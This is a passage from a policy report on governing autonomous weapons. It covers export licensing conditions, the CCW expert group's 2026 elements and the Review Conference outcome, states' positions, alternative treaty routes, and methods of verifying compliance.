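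A buyer's promise that a person will choose each target is hard to check. The exporter could require the buyer to keep records at the control station of who marked each target, and to hand them over after a suspicious strike. An army at war may refuse, because the records would reveal its tactics. The records would not help much if the drone chose its target after losing contact with the station.

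A technical limit is more dependable. The exporter could deliver the drone without the code it would need to select targets on its own, and design its computer to accept only updates signed by the manufacturer. The buyer could still replace the computer, but that takes more skill than changing a setting.

The signed updates would also give the manufacturer, and indirectly its government, power over another country's weapons, and many armies would object to that. The US government would be asking foreign buyers to depend on suppliers in a way that NSPM-11 rejects for US agencies.

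Test evidence fits the licensing process better because the exporter can supply it before approval, when the government has the most leverage. The January 2026 chip rule already made independent testing a condition for some exports, although those tests measure a chip's performance, not safety. For an attack drone, officials could ask how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for targets in terrain like the buyer's.

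The test results would need protection, since an enemy could use them to learn which decoys work. Small companies might also struggle to pay for the trials. A government could reduce the cost by requiring new tests only when an update adds a type of target or lets the drone choose targets for the first time. The existing license would cover routine corrections.

Enforcement would depend on what the buyer still needs from the exporter. An army that flies an MQ-9 for 20 years needs spare parts, training and software, which the exporter can withhold. An army that uses up small attack drones needs new ones every month, so an exporter that licensed them in monthly batches could stop the next delivery after a breach. The threat would be less effective against a buyer that could get a similar drone from another country within weeks.

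## Negotiations on international rules

An exporter's conditions bind only its own customers, and a buyer who dislikes them can often find another seller. A rule that all states accepted would be harder to avoid. Governments have discussed such a rule in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but not on whether it will be legally binding.

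### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is mostly a framework, with its restrictions set out in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can decline the rest, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

New rules usually start in a group of governmental experts, which reports to the parties. The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol even though it would be free not to join. A state may well want to block one, because a widely accepted protocol would put political pressure on states that stayed outside it.

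The CCW discussions began in 2014, and the expert group has led them since 2017, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The 2021 Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. In May 2023 the experts agreed that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of autonomous weapons' operations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023). That November the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political commitment or a set of guidelines.

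### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on this task between 2024 and 2026. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had to stop the clock so that the last session could run late. The following week he presented the result at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records his summary of the elements.

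The characterization in paragraph 25 determines which weapons the other elements apply to, based on what a system can do. Nigeria supported it as functional and "technologically neutral", according to a United Nations transcript. Because the characterization is neutral in this way, the text covers weapons that follow a fixed rule as well as those that use AI.

The prohibitions closely follow existing humanitarian law. The December 2025 draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with that law. It would also ban aiming them at civilians and using any whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with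 the law.

Most of these rules add little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that forces cannot use lawfully. The rule on anticipated effects is more useful because a military lawyer can ask the people who want to use a drone what it is likely to attack in a given area over the next hour. If they cannot explain this, they may not launch it there.

The text also requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law. The December draft listed measures that states should take to achieve this. They should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit its target types, area, operating time and number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, and it should either allow people to deactivate it in time or have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Some armed forces already set such limits under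 their own policies.

The order of "judgement" and "control" may affect whether the control has to be human. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while in the September transcripts Türkiye's delegate and the chair both speak of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses the September wording, a government could claim that only the judgment has to be human and that software may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch interprets the report as requiring human control as well.

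The remaining elements concern precautions before use and responsibility afterwards. States should review each weapon's legality, test it, train its operators, and reduce both bias in its data and automation bias in its users. Commanders and governments cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine.

### What the text lost on the way

The adopted report is weaker than the December 2025 draft in several places.

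| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling | States shall not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures | Deleted on 3 September 2026 |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when they design and develop a weapon | References removed before adoption |
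| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed before adoption |
| Targets | Use only against military objects, within a defined perimeter | Restriction on targets gone by July 2026 |

In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained why he had deleted the paragraph on making and selling these weapons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but he thought "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. He left the subject for possible later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to mention the risk that someone might divert such weapons after a sale.

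The group also removed wording added after the December draft. By July 2026 the draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it called for traceability and explainability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described these requirements as essential to meaningful human control, but some delegations did not regard the words as agreed terms of humanitarian law. The chair tried to define them more closely, and the group then dropped them in its last two days. This was probably the most damaging cut for anyone who tests weapons, because a duty to show reliability would have given them an international basis for demanding more trials.

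Human Rights Watch blames the changes on certain states, "including Russia and the United States". Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The report creates no legal duties. Hours before its adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

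### The four example systems under the text

| System | Does the text cover it? | What would it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic defense gun | Yes | Limits on targets, area and time, and a way to switch it off |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Link-loss drone | Only if it can choose another target by itself | Limits on its search, and a way to end it |
| Targeting software | No, as long as people choose the targets and order the strikes | Nothing beyond existing law |

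A navy should have little trouble using its defense gun within the rules. The crew already supervises it, and an incoming missile looks very different from most civilian objects. The crew would still have to restrict the gun's settings near an airport or a busy air route, where the effects of automatic fire are harder to limit.

As long as the link-loss drone can follow only the tank that its operator marked, the operator can fulfill the duty to verify the target before launch, as the Lieber Institute explains. If an update lets the drone search for other tanks, the text would require the commander to limit where and how long it searches.

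The December draft accepted self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation by an operator, so the army could use a timer to destroy a jammed drone after ten minutes without a target. The army could then keep the drone's search function, as long as it could anticipate and limit what the drone did in those ten minutes.

Targeting software is the largest gap. The precautions against automation bias would suit Maven or Lavender well, but they apply only to autonomous weapons.

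### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, one banning certain autonomous weapons and the other allowing the rest under conditions. Switzerland told the expert group that its text had to keep "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The dispute is mainly about which weapons to ban.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, such as a drone that keeps changing its target description in combat until nobody can tell what it will attack next. Human Rights Watch (2021) similarly proposed banning weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and requiring such control over all others.

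The September text partly covers unpredictable weapons through its rule on effects, but it does not ban targeting people. In August the ICRC proposed prohibiting the development or use of autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The same words appear in the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover weapons whose target description represents people in some other way, such as a heat signature shaped like a human body.

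The ICRC gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. Police forces might adopt it, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of it.

The difficulty of recognizing surrender is a persuasive reason to ban these weapons. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to remotely piloted drones because the pilots could see their gestures and guide them across the lines. Software would have to interpret the same gestures correctly, often from men covered in mud or half hidden by trees. Defenders of these weapons can reply that human soldiers also kill people who are trying to surrender, and that software might one day do better. If trials showed this, it would be a reason to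 reconsider a ban, but the possibility doesn't justify fielding the weapons before then.

A stronger objection to a ban concerns places where only soldiers are present. An army holding a trench line that all civilians left two years ago might want a drone that can attack approaching infantry when jamming has cut it off from its pilot. A ban would remove that option when the army's own soldiers were in danger. But the drone would still have to recognize wounded and surrendering soldiers, who are most likely to be found in such places.

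The ban would not protect everyone inside a target. A drone could still legally attack a tank and kill its crew, because the tank triggers the attack. The ban also would not affect the bombing of a man listed by a program like Lavender if an officer approved the strike.

The ICRC wants the weapons that remain legal to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian object can also become a lawful target through its use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is back in civilian service when a weapon strikes. Tanks do not change in this way, so relying on an outdated target description is less dangerous.

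This limit would reduce an army's options in towns, where many targets are ordinary buildings that the enemy has occupied. The army could still attack them with a weapon whose operator picks the building. The proposal would therefore stop machines from choosing targets when context matters most, while still letting them choose when the object itself mostly shows whether it is a military target. Machines could still mistake civilian objects for military ones that look similar.

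### The Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. Three campaign organizations asked for a mandate of only one year (Human Rights Watch, 2026), arguing that a decade of expert talks had already clarified the main issues.

Several figures for the level of support circulated that autumn, and they measure different things:

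- In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.
- In August, the campaign counted 130 countries that favored a binding instrument in general, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).
- At the midpoint of the conference, its count of states that supported one there was 98, as announced in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
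- In September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations after the experts' work, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. A year earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

The first figure is the largest partly because a General Assembly vote commits a government to very little. The fourth figure is the best guide to which governments would negotiate from this text.

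The seven states' proposal failed. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties settled on "develop" instead. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV gives the agreed verb as "elaborate".

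The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November. It decided that the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch had already said in March that this deadline would realistically slip. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, founder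 of the legal advocacy group Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the experts had to formulate elements for an instrument. They now have to develop the instrument itself and take a position on its legal form. But the reference to applying and implementing humanitarian law may help the opponents, who could argue that a new ban on targeting people goes beyond applying existing law and is therefore outside the group's task.

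The 2028 recommendation will probably need consensus too, so any party that opposes a binding protocol could block it, as it could in November. The experts may finish a text that some governments call a treaty and others call guidance. A detailed non-binding text would still have some use, because ministries could copy it into their own directives.

The conference also showed how fragile the CCW has become. Procedural disagreements prevented the parties from formally reviewing how states carry out the convention and its existing protocols. Stop Killer Robots complained that many discussions excluded observers and campaigners, so outsiders know little about which states asked for which changes.

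### Why governments disagree

Russia opposes new rules more openly than any other state. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully, that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or bans, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons can "significantly reduce" harm, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States also argues that existing law is enough.

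The claim about existing law is correct, but that law does not specify how long a drone may search by itself or what evidence a legal review needs. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", a problem that allies fighting together already have.

The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm may be true of some of them. A missile that can detect a school bus and abort is better than one that cannot. But the public has no error rates to check the claim against. A government that believed its weapons were more precise would lose little by accepting a duty to prove that they were predictable and reliable. A stronger argument against international rules is that rivals might sign them and then ignore them.

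Supporters of a treaty mandate mostly argue that it is urgent. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy". Austria's delegate insisted that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the issues the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Some evidence supports this, since delegations made their hardest demands only when the group had to adopt a text. But a deadline did not make Russia or the United States accept binding rules in November, and talks under a treaty mandate might have deadlocked in the same way.

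Many governments stand between these camps. Britain praised the September report and wanted a new mandate that would "preserve the consensus", but did not ask for a treaty at that meeting. France stressed that the text was not a treaty but was willing to accept it as it stood. Japan, Australia and South Korea also supported the chair's draft with few demands. Their priority was to keep Russia, China and the United States in the negotiations, so a weak agreement that included all three was more attractive than a strong one without them.

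China told the same meeting that it supported further development of rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Its own proposal would ban only weapons that meet a very narrow definition, so China can publicly support a ban while developing nearly every autonomous weapon that an army is likely to want. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum article based on interviews, Chinese delegates do not see the definition as narrow because they expect rapid technical progress, above all in the United States, to produce weapons with no human oversight.

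India prefers the CCW to any other forum and has considered a binding treaty premature. In 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that a parallel process would duplicate the Geneva talks. India faces two nuclear-armed neighbors and has a growing drone industry, so it has little reason to accept limits before China does. The consensus rule allows it to block any CCW protocol it opposes.

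Ukraine would benefit from rules that Russia obeyed, because Russian drones kill Ukrainian civilians. But Ukraine's own forces depend on drones that can finish an attack despite jamming, and some of these drones can recognize infantry. If Ukraine obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and Russia ignored it, more Ukrainians would die. Ukraine has endorsed the non-binding US declaration on military AI, which does not ban such weapons.

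### Treaties that one state cannot block

If the CCW talks fail again, supporters could turn to procedures that do not depend on Russian or American consent. Stop Killer Robots has pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol to the UN secretary-general, who then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, the secretary-general convenes a negotiating conference open to all states.

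A majority of the 128 parties is 65, so the 70 that supported negotiations in September would be enough even if five changed their minds. But some of those supporters may be unwilling to overrule Russia and the United States in the one forum they both accept. Opponents could also attend the conference and demand consensus there, since Article 8 requires the full participation of all states represented.

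A few states could not block a General Assembly process, because the Assembly decides by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after three states had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Resolution 80/57 of the UN General Assembly asked CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the committee vote of October 2026 went further. The Assembly could also discuss police use and human rights, which fall largely outside a convention on armed conflict. Russia has said that moving the talks to another forum would be counterproductive, and it would probably stay away or vote against the result.

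Willing states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as Canada and others did with anti-personnel mines. After a CCW Review Conference produced only partial restrictions on mines in 1996, these states agreed on a complete ban in 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, but not the United States, Russia, China or India. Legal trade in these mines still almost stopped, and some non-members limited their use of them because the weapon had become stigmatized.

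This model has lost some of its appeal. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Mines were also easier to ban than autonomous drones would be. They had limited value for the richest armies, whereas many armies consider autonomous drones essential to their future. Anyone who found a mine could recognize it, but a banned drone could look exactly like a permitted one.

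A treaty among willing states would still bind its members, and it could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW's consensus rule has kept out of its text. It would do the most good if it included countries that make drones or their components, because otherwise it would mainly restrict states that had no plans to build such weapons.

### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Britain, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not Russia, China or India. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training against automation bias, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in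 unintended ways. The declaration contains no bans and no complaints procedure.

The declaration's advantage over the CCW text is that it covers military AI in general, so its commitments on training and testing apply to software that recommends targets as well as to drones that find them. But it isn't legally binding, so a government that endorsed it and then let officers approve targets without any training would break a political commitment without violating a treaty.

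The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in February 2023. Their documents have since become more specific, but fewer major powers have supported them. China and the United States both supported the first summit's call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a longer document, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and both China and the United States declined.

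| Route | Who can block it? | Who would probably stay out? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol by consensus | Any party | States that choose not to accept it | Binding on those that accept it |
| Conference under Article 8 | A majority against it, and perhaps any state if the conference requires consensus | Russia, the United States, Israel | Binding on those that accept it |
| General Assembly process | No single state | Russia, the United States, Israel | Binding if it produces a treaty, and only on those that join |
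| Treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the group | Most major military powers | Binding on members |
| Political declaration | Nobody | Russia, China, India | None |
| REAIM summits | Nobody | Varies from summit to summit | None |

These routes can support one another. Officers who learn common testing methods through the declaration or a REAIM summit will find it easier to carry out a treaty later. But governments can also use such meetings to appear active while opposing binding rules in Geneva, so an endorsement alone is weak evidence of whether a state would accept a treaty.

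### Could anyone verify the rules?

Skeptics argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be unverifiable. A missile silo is visible from a satellite, but an inspector who looks at a drone cannot see whether its software selects targets. Its owner could remove the function before an inspection and restore it afterward. Even inspectors who read the code might not be able to predict how a neural network would behave, and governments would not let them read it. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

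The difficulty of verification is a strong argument against a ban on possessing a certain capability, but a rule on use is easier to check because an attack leaves evidence. Investigators can examine fragments, damage, radio recordings and the testimony of survivors. If they recover a drone's computer, they may find the list of objects the drone was programmed to look for. A list that included people would be good evidence of a breach of the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people.

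A treaty could require the control-station records that an exporter might demand from a buyer, along with records of the permitted search area, the time the link failed and the software version. If a weapon struck a bus, investigators could use these records to check whether the bus was inside the permitted area and whether a person had marked it as a target.

Inspectors could check a drone's software version without reading the code. Before using the drone, its owner would calculate a hash of the program, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the program, and deposit it with a neutral body. A different hash at a later check would show that somebody had changed the program. A matching hash would show only that the program was the one the owner had declared, not that it worked well or that every other drone carried it.

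Inspectors could find breaches by checking a random sample of records instead of reading them all. Suppose an army flies 1,000 missions and breaks the rules in 20 of them. An inspector who checks 50 records has almost a two in three chance of finding at least one breach, and one who checks 150 has about a 96% chance. This assumes that the records are complete and unforged, and that each breach is visible in them. No state in the talks has offered outsiders this kind of access, and an army at war would probably refuse it.

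Arms treaties without inspectors have a mixed record. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet no army has openly fielded a laser designed to blind people since it was agreed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program while it was a party. States seem more likely to keep unverified promises when they see little military value in breaking them, and many governments expect autonomous weapons to have great military value.

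A treaty would need different kinds of evidence to check compliance with different rules. States could use records to check limits on area and duration, and shared summaries to check duties to test and review weapons. A ban on targeting people would depend more on investigations after attacks, which would find some violations late and miss others. Even so, the rules would give officers in law-abiding armies a clear standard to follow and prosecutors elsewhere a clearly defined violation to prove.
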